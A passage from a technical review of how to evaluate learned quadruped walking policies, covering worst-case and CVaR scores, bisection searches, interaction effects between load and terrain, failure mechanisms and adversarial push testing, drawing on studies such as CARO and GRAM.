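A worst-case score depends only on the worst cell in the grid. If the grid includes a load that no policy can carry, every method scores zero and the score can't be used to compare them.

The worst cell tends to look worse than it is, for the same reason that the best of several checkpoints tends to look better. If a policy's true success rate is 80 per cent in all 25 cells of a grid and each cell gets 100 rollouts, the lowest observed rate will average about 72 per cent. Re-estimating that cell's rate from fresh rollouts removes this bias too.

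Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Lipschitz-Regularized Critics Lead to Policy Robustness Against Transition Dynamics Uncertainty*, report how the worst case changes as conditions move away from normal, rather than a single worst case. They scaled a simulated robot's mass and friction between 0.2 and 1.8 times normal on an 11 by 11 grid, then took the lowest average return in each square ring of cells around the center. But the innermost ring has 8 cells and the outermost has 40, so chance alone lowers the minimum more at the edge.

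Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst cell. For n scores and a chosen fraction α, it is the average of the lowest αn scores, with αn rounded up. It equals the mean when α = 1 and the minimum when αn rounds up to 1. *RCSP* (2026), a study of robots navigating among moving obstacles, uses CVaR to choose commands because a single extreme simulated future can dominate the worst case, while the mean can hide rare dangers. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2025) applies CVaR to the returns of walking robots.

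*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes CVaR as the expected score after the most harmful change to the probabilities of the outcomes, where no outcome can become more than 1/α times as likely. With α = 1/4, CVaR is the lowest average score the policy could have if no load became more than four times as common as in the test.

A paper that reports an average over the worst fifth has to state whether it sorted rollouts or cells. If each rollout scores 1 for success and 0 for a fall, the worst fifth of rollouts averages zero whenever at least a fifth of them fail. It is more informative to average the rollouts in each cell first, then take the worst fifth of cells.

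### Finding a breakpoint by bisection

Bisection can find a breakpoint without measuring the whole curve. It tests a value in the middle of the range, continues in the upper half if the policy passes and in the lower half if it fails, and repeats this until the highest pass and the lowest failure are neighbors. With n values, it takes at most log₂(n + 1) tests, rounded up. For loads from 0 to 16 kg in half-kilogram steps, that is at most 6 tests instead of 33, or 600 rollouts instead of 3,300 at 100 rollouts per load.

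Like the search over terrain levels described earlier, bisection relies on performance falling steadily, which isn't guaranteed even for payload. *Feeling Through the Load* tested a simulated quadruped with payloads of 2, 4 and 6 kg, pulling on them with forces of 6 to 30 newtons. Failures of the robot or its payload were most common under strong pulls on light payloads, probably because 30 newtons is more than the weight of a 2 kg payload but only half the weight of a 6 kg one. If the policy passed at 4 kg, bisection would go on to 6 kg and never test 2 kg. Testing a few widely spaced values first, then bisecting only where the results cross the threshold, reduces this risk.

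Noise is a problem too, because one wrong result sends the search into the wrong half for good. RoboGauge, the test suite in *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, passes a level when success over five runs exceeds 80 per cent, which means all five must succeed. A policy with a true success rate of 90 per cent passes with probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. The success rate that gives an even chance of passing is 87 per cent. (An appendix to the paper describes three runs instead of five, which would lower it to 79 per cent.)

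These errors add up over a search. Suppose a policy's true success rates on ten levels are 100, 100, 100, 99, 98, 95, 90, 75, 40 and 5 per cent. Level 7 is the hardest with at least 90 per cent success. A bisection that starts at level 5 and passes a level only if all five rollouts succeed returns level 7 in 32 per cent of searches, an easier level in 47 per cent and a harder one in 21 per cent. With 100 rollouts per test and more than 80 successes needed to pass, it would return level 7 about nine times in ten. That takes 400 rollouts instead of 20, but a full sweep with 100 rollouts at each level would take 1,000.

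On a real robot, raising the load in small steps is often safer than bisection because the test can stop at the first fall. Bisection may start with a load far too heavy for the robot and cause several falls.

### Twenty-five conditions in *CARO*

*CARO* shows how much the choice of summary can matter. The method gives an ordinary walking policy one extra input, the difference at each joint between the commanded torque and the torque that the measured joint motion should need. A simple model of the robot, which treats the trunk as fixed in space, estimates the needed torque. A payload changes the difference, so the policy can respond to the load without measuring it.

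The study compared CARO with three other methods. One was a plain PPO policy with no way to adapt. RMA used the kind of adaptation module Kumar and colleagues introduced, and RL2AC combined a learned estimate of the context with an adaptive controller that adds torque at the joints. All four trained on flat ground with the same reward and randomization, including −1 to 3 kg of added mass.

In the grid of five terrains and five trunk masses, the mass multiples of 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 added 0, 2.8, 5.6, 8.4 and 11.2 kg. Only flat ground and the first two loads were in the training range, so the 25 cells divide like this:

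| Terrain | 0 or 2.8 kg added | 5.6, 8.4 or 11.2 kg added |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2 cells, nothing new | 3 cells, new load |
| Slope, rough slope, stepping stones, waves | 8 cells, new terrain | 12 cells, new load and terrain |

A plain mean over the grid therefore gives nearly half its weight to cells where both load and terrain are new, and only 8 per cent to conditions like those in training. Cells with new terrain get four fifths of the weight in total.

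Each cell had 1,024 rollouts, and a rollout succeeded if the robot covered 10 metres in 15 seconds without falling. This requires an average speed of at least 0.67 metres per second, so a robot that walked safely but more slowly would fail. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the row for the three lightest loads is calculated from the other rows.

| Condition | CARO | RMA | RL2AC | Plain PPO |
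|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 94.9 | 92.6 | 70.3 | about 54 |
| Slope | 94.4 | 90.0 | 72.7 | 54.2 |
| Rough slope | 65.0 | 74.0 | 34.7 | 36.4 |
| Stepping stones | 89.4 | 76.5 | 69.4 | 41.1 |
| Waves | 91.9 | 75.6 | 59.0 | 50.2 |
| Loads 1.0× to 2.0×, all terrains | 94.6 | 95.9 | 87.0 | 78.3 |
| Load 2.5×, all terrains | 87.4 | 84.6 | 44.9 | 1.0 |
| Load 3.0×, all terrains | 64.5 | 36.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
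| All 25 cells | 87.1 | 81.7 | 61.2 | 47.2 |

CARO did better than RMA on every terrain except the rough slope, where RMA led by 9 points. RMA had a slightly higher reward per step (0.0145 against 0.0143) and a smaller error in forward and sideways velocity (0.097 against 0.105 metres per second). CARO had a smaller turning error and walked farther on average, 13.2 metres against 12.8.

### The heaviest load decides the order

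CARO leads RMA by 5.4 points over the whole grid, entirely because it is far better at the 3.0× load. At loads up to 2.5×, the averages are 92.8 per cent for CARO and 93.1 for RMA. This is effectively a tie, since random variation between rollouts alone gives the difference a standard error of about 0.25 points.

How much this matters depends on how often the robot will carry such a load. If the other four loads are equally common, CARO scores higher when the 3.0× load makes up more than about 1 per cent of use. RORL's weights, which are larger for heavy loads, would widen CARO's lead to almost 10 points.

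CARO also has the better CVaR. The worst fifth of the grid is five cells, and RMA's worst five average at most 36.4 per cent, the average of its five cells at 3.0×. The published averages imply at least 40 per cent for CARO, because its failures are spread over too many terrains to fit into five cells. The averages don't show which method does better in its worst cell, because the paper doesn't separately report CARO's result at 3.0× on the rough slope, which could be very low.

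The paper also gives two different means for CARO, 88.6 per cent in the text and 87.1 in the table. The five terrain results average 87.1. If 88.6 were correct, CARO would average 94.6 per cent without the 3.0× load and stay ahead of RMA.

The study reports only one training run per method, which is a larger source of uncertainty. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of 10 points across runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 14, so a 5-point lead could easily reverse if both methods were retrained. The 28-point lead at 3.0× is stronger evidence, but runs may also differ more under that load.

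### Sudden loads and a real robot

In the grid, each robot carries its load from the start. In a separate simulation of 100 runs on flat ground at 0.8 metres per second, the trunk's mass suddenly doubled from 5.6 to 11.2 kg after three seconds. The figures below are approximate.

| Method | Velocity error before (m/s) | Velocity error after (m/s) | Turning error after (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARO | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
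| RMA | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| RL2AC | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Plain PPO | 0.075 | 0.125 | 0.18 |

CARO and RMA had similar average velocity errors after the change, though RMA's speed dropped more at first and varied more between runs. They differed more clearly in turning. CARO's extra input rose at every knee, most in the rear legs, so it carried information about both the amount of weight and its location. At the gain used, the estimate takes half a second to register about 63 per cent of a sudden change.

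The researchers also ran CARO on a DeepRobotics Lite3, a small quadruped, and compared it with the plain policy:

- With 2.5 kg on its back, CARO walked on a gravel slope, sand, grass and stepping stones. The load was within the training range, so only the terrain was new.
- With 2.5 kg attached to one side, CARO kept its heading at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, while the plain policy leaned towards the load and drifted off course. Each policy had three trials.
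- After a drop from a platform 0.2 metres high, CARO recovered in three trials out of three and the plain policy in none.
- As the load rose in half-kilogram steps, CARO still walked with 8.5 kg, whereas the plain policy failed at 6.5 kg.

If the plain policy's true success rate after the drop were 50 per cent, it would still fail three times in a row in one experiment out of eight. CARO's three successes make a real difference more likely, but they don't give a precise success rate. These hardware comparisons didn't include RMA, so they don't help decide between it and CARO. The policy on the robot also differed from the one in the sweep, since it received the five latest observations instead of one and had no direct measurement of the trunk's velocity.

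The heaviest load in the sweep was 11.2 kg, equal to the robot's own weight and 2.7 kg more than CARO carried on the real robot. The result that puts CARO ahead of RMA therefore comes from a load that the robot was not shown to carry in hardware tests.

### When two changes interact

Twelve of the 25 cells combine a new load with new terrain. Whether the combination is harder than its parts suggest is a question about interaction, and averages by terrain and by load can't answer it. Suppose two policies have these success rates:

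| Condition | First policy (%) | Second policy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Light load, flat ground | 100 | 90 |
| Heavy load, flat ground | 80 | 90 |
| Light load, rough ground | 80 | 90 |
| Heavy load, rough ground | 60 | 50 |

Both policies average 90 per cent on flat ground, 70 on rough ground, 90 with the light load and 70 with the heavy one. But the first loses 20 points for each change and 40 for both, while the second loses points only when the changes are combined. Similarly, the published averages are consistent with any success rate from 0 to about 70 per cent for CARO at 3.0× on the rough slope.

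Testing for interaction takes the four separate results. Let s₀ be the success rate under normal conditions, s_L with the load alone, s_R with roughness alone and s_LR with both. There are two common predictions for s_LR if the changes don't interact:

- **Additive:** s_L + s_R − s₀. The two losses in percentage points simply add up.
- **Multiplicative:** s_L × s_R / s₀. Each change removes the same share of successes whether or not the other is present.

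With s₀ at 95 per cent, s_L at 80 and s_R at 60, the additive prediction is 45 per cent and the multiplicative one is 50.5. An observed rate of 48 per cent would be better than the additive prediction but worse than the multiplicative one, so the researcher needs to choose a scale before looking at the results. The multiplicative scale makes sense if load and roughness cause falls independently, because the robot then has to survive both. The additive scale is more natural for counting extra falls, but it can predict success rates below zero.

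Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, ran this kind of test on a model that controls a simulated robot arm using camera images and written instructions. They applied six changes separately and in all 15 pairs, with 2,000 trials each. The model's success rate was 97.1 per cent under normal conditions, 57.3 per cent with the camera moved, 71.5 per cent with image noise and 36.7 per cent with both changes. The result for both changes falls between the additive prediction of 31.7 per cent and the multiplicative prediction of 42.2 per cent.

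The paper reports consistently negative interactions. Its measure compares how often each change appears among successful trials. This measure has the same sign as s₀ × s_LR − s_L × s_R, so it tests the multiplicative prediction. All 15 pairs did worse than that prediction, but only 7 did worse than the additive prediction, and the other 8 did better. For camera position combined with the arm's starting pose, the additive prediction was −0.7 per cent. The paper's significance tests gave p-values below 0.05 for 12 pairs, 5 of which remain significant after Holm's correction.

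These results come from a vision-based arm and are weak evidence of how load and roughness combine for a walking robot. The same calculation would work for *CARO*'s grid if all 25 success rates were available. With 1,024 rollouts per cell, the standard error of an additive interaction is at most 3.1 percentage points for a given policy. To draw a conclusion about the method, one would need to repeat the calculation for several training runs.

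## Where learned walking breaks down

A low success rate at 9 kg shows that a robot often fell or stopped, but not why. The remedy depends on the cause, because a policy that misjudges its load needs different training, while a robot with weak motors needs new hardware.

Learned policies don't always fail outside their training range. In *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026), a four-legged robot galloped across gaps 0.8 m wide after training with gaps of at most 0.55 m. It also climbed stairs with a limp, moving three legs together, which it had never done in training.

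### Four methods near and far from their training range

Queeney and colleagues compared four methods on the Unitree Go2, all trained on flat, solid ground with −1 to 3 kg of added mass. The first is plain domain randomization. The second, which they call contextual RL, is the teacher-student approach, in which an adaptation module estimates the context. The third, robust RL, trains against an adversary that shoves the robot. The fourth is GRAM, their proposed method, which combines contextual and robust RL.

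GRAM's adaptation module takes in the last 16 time steps, about a third of a second, along with some random numbers. It makes eight estimates of the context from the same history, each with different random numbers. Training pulls all eight towards the correct answer, but only for histories that occur in training. The estimates therefore tend to agree on familiar histories and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The policy receives

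z = αμ, where α = exp(−β max(V − δ, 0))

Here μ is the average of the eight estimates and V measures how much they disagree. The policy gets the average estimate when they agree (α = 1) and a vector close to zero when they disagree strongly (α near 0). In training, the policy receives zeros on the robots that the adversary shoves, so it learns to walk more sturdily when it receives them. The researchers chose δ and β so that α equals 1 for 90 per cent of familiar histories and drops to 0.01 or less for about 1 per cent.

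The near tests added 6 kg, a 5-degree incline, 5 cm of roughness or a frozen back hip to conditions from the training range. The far tests used 9 kg, a 10-degree incline, 10 cm of roughness or a frozen joint chosen at random. The table gives average velocity-tracking returns, normalized to between 0 and 1. The last row gives results for a version of GRAM with the same mix of ordinary and adversarial training but an ordinary adaptation module, which never switches to zeros.

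| Method | Training range | Near tests | Far tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual RL | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
| Robust RL | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM with an ordinary module | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |

Contextual RL starts with the highest score but loses more than half of it, while robust RL starts with the lowest and loses the least. Their scores are close on the near tests, so a sweep that stopped at 6 kg and 5 degrees could have missed the difference. Each score also averages results from four unrelated changes, so a method could get 0.42 by doing moderately badly on all four or by coping with three and failing completely on the other.

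### Widening the training range reverses the order

Queeney and colleagues then retrained every method with added masses from −1 to 9 kg and repeated the 9 kg test. With the original range, robust RL had outperformed contextual RL and domain randomization. With the wider range, contextual RL did best because its module had now trained on such loads, while robust RL was too cautious. GRAM performed much like robust RL after the first training and much like contextual RL after the second.

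Both tests used the same robot and load, so the claim that robust RL handles 9 kg better than contextual RL is incomplete without the training range. The result also suggests that the original contextual policy failed for lack of training with that load, since the same method could learn to carry it.

On the real robot, the researchers used policies trained with the original range and ran five trials per method in each condition:

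| Condition | GRAM | Robust RL | Contextual RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg payload | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Slippery surface | 5/5 | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5/5 | 4/5 | 0/5 |
| Total | 15/15 | 12/15 | 2/15 |

Five trials give only a rough success rate, but the difference between 5/5 and 0/5 is clear. Many of contextual RL's failures happened as the ground changed, such as when the robot first stepped onto the foam or the slippery whiteboard. The robot trained with robust RL had learned a wide, cautious gait and got stuck.

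In the easier conditions, where every trial succeeded, the three methods differed most in speed uphill. On a 5-degree incline, GRAM took 10.0 seconds to cover six metres, robust RL 10.9 and contextual RL 12.5. On a 5-degree decline, all three took about 7 seconds.

### Five mechanisms and their signatures

These results suggest that a learned gait can fail in several ways. Each tends to produce a pattern in a sweep, and an extra recording can help confirm it.

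| Mechanism | Pattern in the sweep | Recording to add |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation module gets unfamiliar histories | Performance drops past the edge of the training range, and the drop moves when the range widens | Estimated context beside the true one |
| Gait suits one difficulty | Performance peaks near the final training difficulty and falls on both sides | Foot clearance and stride length |
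| Motors reach their limit | Different methods and training runs fail at about the same load | Torque at each joint as a share of its limit |
| Conditions change suddenly | The robot copes if the condition is there from the start, but not if it begins midway | Time of each fall after the change |
| Excessive caution | Survival is high but progress is slow, even in ordinary conditions | Speed, width of stance and time of any fall |

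GRAM's α is one recording that can help identify the first mechanism. It fell under large loads with the original training range but stayed high with the wider one. Even when it fell, α was moderate on average and low only at certain time steps. An ordinary module has no such signal, but in simulation the experimenter can compare its output with the encoder's output for the true context. The comparison is easier still if the module expresses its estimate in kilograms. An output that levels off at 3 kg under a 9 kg load would be strong evidence of a bad estimate.

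A bad estimate may still not be what makes the robot fall. In simulation, domain randomization, which has no module to produce a bad estimate, scored almost the same as contextual RL in the far tests. This doesn't rule out bad estimates, because a policy without a module can fail for other reasons. But GRAM with an ordinary module scored 0.55, 0.13 above contextual RL and only 0.03 below full GRAM. Most of the improvement in the far tests therefore came from training with shoves rather than from detecting unfamiliar histories.

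Giving a policy more information can make it less reliable outside its training range. Ciebielski, Burgio and Khadiv (2024), in *Contact-conditioned learning of multi-gait locomotion policies*, trained four policies to imitate a model-based controller on a simulated Go2. One received the desired velocity and gait, another the time and place of the next footfalls, a third the footfalls and the gait, and the fourth all of these. They tested each policy on a grid of 221 velocities per gait, about a fifth of which lay inside the training range. The four did about equally well inside the range, but outside it the policy with all the inputs had the shortest survival times. The researchers suggest that it overfitted to redundant information, though they didn't test this explanation.

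Motor saturation is easier to check. The torque calculation gives a rough upper limit on the load, and a recording shows whether a joint reached its limit before the fall or only once the robot was already tipping. GRAM and robust RL both carried 9 kg in every hardware trial, so the motors were strong enough for the task. Contextual RL could still have overloaded them by using a worse posture or keeping fewer feet on the ground. The recording would then show saturation, but a better gait would fix the problem without new motors.

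### Falling before the policy can adapt

An adaptation module needs time to collect data after conditions change. Li, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, trained a module that estimates added mass and restrictions on joint movement from the last 20 time steps. When they changed either one suddenly, the estimate took about 0.4 seconds to reach the new value. At 50 steps a second, the 20-step history also takes 0.4 seconds to clear of data from before the change.

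A robot can fall in that time. A body balanced at height h above its feet behaves at first like an upside-down pendulum, and without correction its lean grows by a factor of 2.7 every √(h/g) seconds. For a trunk 0.3 m above the ground, this interval is 0.17 seconds, so a lean of 1 degree would grow to about 10 degrees in 0.4 seconds. In practice the policy keeps correcting the lean, but with a wrong estimate of the load.

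Some methods need much longer to adapt. *LocoFormer* (2025) presents a single policy with a long memory for many different robots. After the experimenters locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on the other three legs after 2 to 3 seconds. A robot with wheels on its feet took 7 to 8 seconds to start walking effectively after its wheels locked. In very unstable cases, the policy failed on its first attempt and adapted over later ones. A sweep that ends each rollout at the first fall would record the first failure and miss the later recovery.

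To separate slow adaptation from a lack of skill, an experimenter can run each condition twice, once with it present from the start and once with it introduced midway. *CARO*'s sudden payload test is of the second kind. If falls cluster in the first half second after the change and the robot otherwise walks well, the transition is the problem. Slow adaptation doesn't fully explain Contextual RL's hardware results, since it failed all five trials with the 9 kg payload, where the ground never changed.

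### Failure on easier ground

A policy that handles difficult terrain does not always handle easy terrain. *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* (Tidd, 2023) includes an early example, first published in 2020. A simulated two-legged robot with a depth camera learned a separate policy for each of five types of obstacle. Training increased the difficulty through ten levels, and the tests used the easiest level, 20 per cent below the final level, the final level, and 20 per cent above it. The table shows the average percentage of the course that the robot covered in 500 trials.

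| Test level | Curved path | Gaps | Hurdles | Stairs | Stepping stones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 100.0 | 45.3 | 24.5 | 88.1 | 12.5 |
| 20% below final | 100.0 | 15.4 | 62.3 | 80.2 | 87.4 |
| Final | 99.9 | 72.3 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 60.5 |
| 20% above final | 94.5 | 11.5 | 32.5 | 50.5 | 26.7 |

Only the curved path and the stairs follow the expected pattern. On stepping stones, the robot covered 87.4 per cent of the course when the difficulty was 20 per cent below the final level, but only 12.5 per cent at the easiest level, where the stones were 4 cm apart instead of 40. The policy for gaps did best at the final width of 1 metre and much worse when the gaps were 20 per cent narrower or wider.

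The robot had trained on the easiest stones, but only while outside forces held it up and guided its joints. Training raised the difficulty to its final level before removing this support, so the robot never practised on easy stones without help.

Tidd and colleagues concluded that the policy for gaps had overfitted to the final difficulty, and suggested training on several difficulties at once. A gait with a fixed long stride would explain the results for stones and gaps. Recording where each foot lands relative to the edges could test this. If the stride length doesn't change when the stones are closer together, the policy is repeating a movement that suits the final spacing. Some of the variation could also be due to luck in training, because there was only one policy for each obstacle.

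### Training on each terrain and testing on all of them

A train-by-test matrix is a systematic way to check for this kind of failure. Each row is a policy trained on one terrain, each column is a test terrain, and the diagonal shows how each policy performs on the terrain it was trained on. If difficulty increases from left to right and top to bottom, the cells below the diagonal show how policies perform on terrain easier than the one they were trained on.

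Ma, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Imitation Learning*, made such a matrix for a simulated Go2, with flat ground and six levels of increasing difficulty. The hardest level had up to 7.3 cm of roughness, 15 cm boxes and 17 cm stairs. Policies trained on hard terrain kept their velocity errors low at every level, while those trained on easy terrain had much larger errors on hard terrain. The policies trained on hard terrain showed no sign of failing on easier ground, perhaps because each level mixed several types of terrain, whereas Tidd's robot finished its training on obstacles of one size.

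The policies trained at harder levels used more energy to achieve this. On flat ground, springs designed in the study to take over part of the leg motors' work replaced 95 per cent of the motor power for the policy trained there, but only 28 per cent for the policy trained at the top level. A matrix of success rates would not have shown this difference.

A policy can lose skills when it trains further on easy terrain. All seven policies started as copies of one that could already walk at every level, and each then trained for another 10,000 updates on a single level. The flat-ground policy's large errors on rough ground therefore reflect a lost ability. But the policies also differed in their penalty on energy use, which Ma and colleagues tuned separately for each level. The penalty was 20 times as large for the flat-ground policy as for the top-level one. A second matrix with the same penalty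 in every row would show how much of the loss came from the terrain.

Zhang and Negrut (2026), in *Learning the Right Abstraction*, compared specialist policies with a generalist on a simulated Humvee. It has wheels instead of legs, but the comparison works the same way. They trained one specialist for rigid ground, another for soft soil and a generalist for both, each inside a learned model of the vehicle's dynamics. They then tested how all three followed a set path in a detailed physics simulator.

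On soft soil, the rigid-ground policy had a median position error of 0.854 m, compared with 0.180 m for the generalist. One likely reason is wheel slip, which is close to zero on rigid ground but around 25 per cent on the soil. The soil policy had the largest errors of the three on both flat and bumpy rigid ground. Every policy completed all 20 runs on every terrain, so a success rate based on finishing would not have shown these differences.

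The generalist also beat each specialist on the specialist's own terrain, with 0.157 m against 0.174 m on flat rigid ground and 0.180 m against 0.231 m on soil. The diagonal of a matrix, which shows each specialist's score on its own terrain, therefore doesn't always show the best score achievable there.

### Three reasons for the same low score

If a robot crosses a slope in only 20 per cent of its runs, there could be several explanations. It may be that no policy could do much better. A better policy might succeed more often, but this one lacks the skill or has lost it. Or the policy may be walking competently but doing something other than what the experimenter wanted.

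Testing the first explanation requires evidence about the task, such as the limits on friction and torque or the score of a reference policy. If no known policy scores much higher than the tested one, the tested policy's regret is small and its low score is weak evidence against it.

Regret is large under both of the other two explanations, so the experimenter has to look at what the robot did to tell them apart. A robot that lacks the skill usually tries to cross and falls, while one that is doing something else may stay upright and in full control for the whole run.

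Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, saw both kinds of behavior on a real Go2. They tested three policies in an indoor facility built to resemble the Moon's surface. Each policy had ten trials of walking forward across the side of an incline. The first, trained on flat ground without randomization, fell in nine trials, within a couple of seconds of starting to climb. The second, also trained on flat ground but with varied friction and robot properties such as mass, fell in some trials and succeeded in others.

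The third policy had trained on slopes of up to 20 degrees. In some trials it crossed the incline, and in the others it stopped partway and stood still. The torso-tilt recordings ended with the robot either upright on flat ground or tilted and motionless on the slope. Counting only falls would have scored these stops as successes, while counting only crossings would have scored them the same as the first policy's falls.

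Naik and colleagues suggest that the policy may have learned to stop in simulation to avoid the penalty for falling. Stopping could earn more reward than trying to walk. With the tracking reward that Rudin and colleagues used and a command of 0.5 m/s, perfect walking earns 1 per step and standing still earns 0.37. If a fall happens immediately and ends the rollout, standing earns more on average whenever the chance of falling while walking is above 63 per cent. A fall penalty equal to half the reward still available lowers that threshold to 42 per cent.

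The experiment didn't test this explanation. The robot could also have stopped because its feet couldn't get enough grip to move forward, or because a joint had reached its torque limit. Torque and foot-slip recordings would help rule these out. A more direct test is to train new policies with a smaller fall penalty and see whether they stop less often and fall more.

### Competence directed at the wrong goal

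*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines goal misgeneralization as performing competently in unfamiliar conditions while pursuing an unintended goal. It can happen when two goals call for the same behavior in training. For example, if a robot's target always lay uphill in training, the policy might learn to climb instead of to reach the target. With the target downhill, the robot would then walk steadily uphill, away from it. It would score as low as a robot that had fallen over, but more balance training wouldn't help.

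The best evidence comes from simpler settings than walking. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) found that policies in grid worlds could learn to pursue the wrong goal when trained with domain randomization, which maximizes average return. If training rarely includes situations where the intended and wrong goals require different behavior, a policy that pursues the wrong one loses little on average. Methods that look for training conditions with high regret were more robust, because a policy with the wrong goal has high regret in those situations. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* trained agents in over 100 different ways and tested each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to study whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behavior in a new environment.

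The robot that stopped on the incline might have done so because stopping earned more reward in training. In that case, the fault lies in the reward, and the stop isn't an example of goal misgeneralization. Simulation can help settle this. If the policy also stops on simulated slopes and gets a higher return than by trying to cross, the reward needs to change. If it reliably crosses simulated slopes but stops on the real incline, something about the new conditions changed its behavior.

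### Giving the policy the true context

A sweep changes the load and measures the result, so it can show that a heavier load causes more falls. It can't show which step in between is responsible, because the load affects the estimated context, the torques and the gait all at once. Recordings narrow this down, but they can mislead about the order of events. For example, a bad estimate just before a fall may have caused a stumble, or an earlier stumble may have produced the history that led to the bad estimate.

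To find out which step causes the falls, the experimenter has to change one step and leave the rest alone. To test the adaptation module, the experimenter runs the same frozen policy from the same starting states twice, once with the module's estimate and once with the true context from the simulator. If the falls disappear with the true context, the estimate was causing them.

Li and colleagues did this in sweeps over trunk mass and joint limits. They gave one frozen policy either the true description of the robot, an estimated one, or the description of a standard Go2 regardless of the actual changes. They scored the estimates as

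S = (R − R_standard) / (R_true − R_standard)

where R is the average return. A score of 0 means that the estimate was no more useful than the standard description, and 1 means that it was as useful as the truth. With the standard description, returns fell quickly as the robot changed. With estimates, they stayed close to those with the true description over most of both sweeps.

The real-robot trials compared estimates with the standard description, but the true description wasn't available. With 5 kg added, the robot succeeded in five of ten trials with estimates and in none with the standard description. With 2.5 kg added, it succeeded in seven with estimates and three with the standard description. Both loads were within the policy's training range of up to 7 kg, so the inaccuracy of the standard description was probably the main reason for the extra failures. The comparison doesn't show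 how a policy trained without any description would have performed.

*Feeling Through the Load* gives a similar comparison for a robot carrying a loose payload while someone pulls on it. In simulation, 19.1 per cent of trials ended early because the robot or the payload failed when the controller received the true pulling force, compared with 19.8 per cent when it received a learned estimate. Better force estimates would therefore have prevented few of those failures. With a cruder estimate that recovered less than half of the force, 33.5 per cent of trials ended early, so the controller depended on this input.

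In a second task, the robot had to use the direction of the pull to choose a way around an obstacle. It succeeded in 92.4 per cent of trials when given the true force and 76.9 per cent when given the learned estimate. The same estimator was good enough for staying upright but limited performance when the force determined the route. The two conditions differed in more than the input, because the researchers had also fine-tuned the policy that used the learned estimate.

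A failure with the true context is harder to interpret when the load is outside the training range. A policy trained with loads up to 3 kg has never received the input for 9 kg, so even the correct value could produce poor commands. Other values, such as the input for 3 kg, are also worth trying. If one of them lets the robot carry 9 kg, the policy can produce a suitable gait but doesn't produce it when given the correct input. If none does, the cause is probably the gaits it has learned or the motors. Repeating the test in simulation with a higher torque limit would then show whether motor torque was the limit.

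## Failures that a fixed grid misses

Most of the sweeps described so far hold load, slope and friction constant throughout each rollout. Outdoors, conditions change from moment to moment and affect one another. A gust may arrive just as a foot slips, and the slip may cause errors in the robot's estimate of its own tilt.

Suppose a test pushes the robot in one of eight directions, and the direction can change every half second. A ten-second rollout then has 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, possible push sequences, and a sweep that keeps the direction constant in each rollout covers only eight of them.

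The timing of a disturbance can matter more than its strength. If a constant force F acts on a mass at rest, attached to a frictionless spring of stiffness k, the mass never moves further than 2F/k from its starting point. If the force reverses at the end of every swing, the mass reaches 4F/k on the second swing and 10F/k on the fifth. A walking robot has damping and a controller that resists the push, but a disturbance that responds to the robot's motion can still do much more harm than a constant one.

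### Static and dynamic worst cases

The static worst case is the lowest performance of a policy π under any one context c that stays fixed throughout the rollout:

min J(π, c), over all c in C

The dynamic worst case lets an adversary choose the context anew at every step:

min J(π, c₀, c₁, c₂, …), with every cₜ in C

The adversary can always keep the context constant, so the dynamic worst case is at least as bad as the static one. Zouitine and colleagues explain in the IWOCS paper that the two problems are equivalent for policies without memory if the set of possible physics is "rectangular", meaning that the physics can differ independently for every combination of state and action. A single fixed choice could then make the robot heavy whenever it leans left and light whenever it leans right. A real payload weighs the same in every state, and a policy with an adaptation module uses memory,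 so this result doesn't generally apply to payload sweeps.

The dynamic worst case can also be too pessimistic, since no real payload jumps between 0 and 9 kg fifty times a second. Pushes, grip, sensor errors and user commands do change quickly, so a realistic test might fix the mass for each rollout and let these vary within it. The RRLS experiments of Zouitine and colleagues keep the physics fixed during each rollout, so they measure only static robustness.

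### A policy trained to make a robot fall

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, searched for dynamic failures by training a second policy, the adversary, to make a walking ANYmal fall. The walking policy stayed frozen. At every step the adversary observed the robot and chose a disturbance within set bounds. PPO trained it to maximize

E[ Σ γᵗ (−aliveₜ + auxₜ) ] − λ ‖W₁‖ ‖W₂‖ ‖W₃‖ …

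Here aliveₜ is 1 until the robot fails, so the adversary loses a point for every step the robot stays up. The term auxₜ rewards the adversary for tilting the robot's trunk, shaking it and pushing joint torques past their limits, so it has a reward to learn from before it causes its first fall.

The last term keeps the disturbances smooth. Wᵢ holds the weights of the network's i-th layer, and ‖Wᵢ‖ is the largest factor by which that layer can magnify a change in its input. The product of these factors limits how sharply the adversary's output can change when the robot's state changes slightly. Without this term, the adversary tended to flip between the two extremes, which real sensor errors rarely do.

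Shi and colleagues first attacked a simple policy that followed Rudin and colleagues' recipe but had no height measurements. The robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second, and the adversary could push its trunk with up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis. They compared it with four standard push tests that used the same force limits:

| Test | Force on the trunk | Runs ending in a fall |
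|---|---|---|
| Constant push | One random force throughout | 0% |
| Changing pushes | New random force every 2 seconds | 0% |
| Maximum pushes | Full force in a new random direction every 2 seconds | 0% |
| Impact | One random force lasting 0.2 seconds | 0% |
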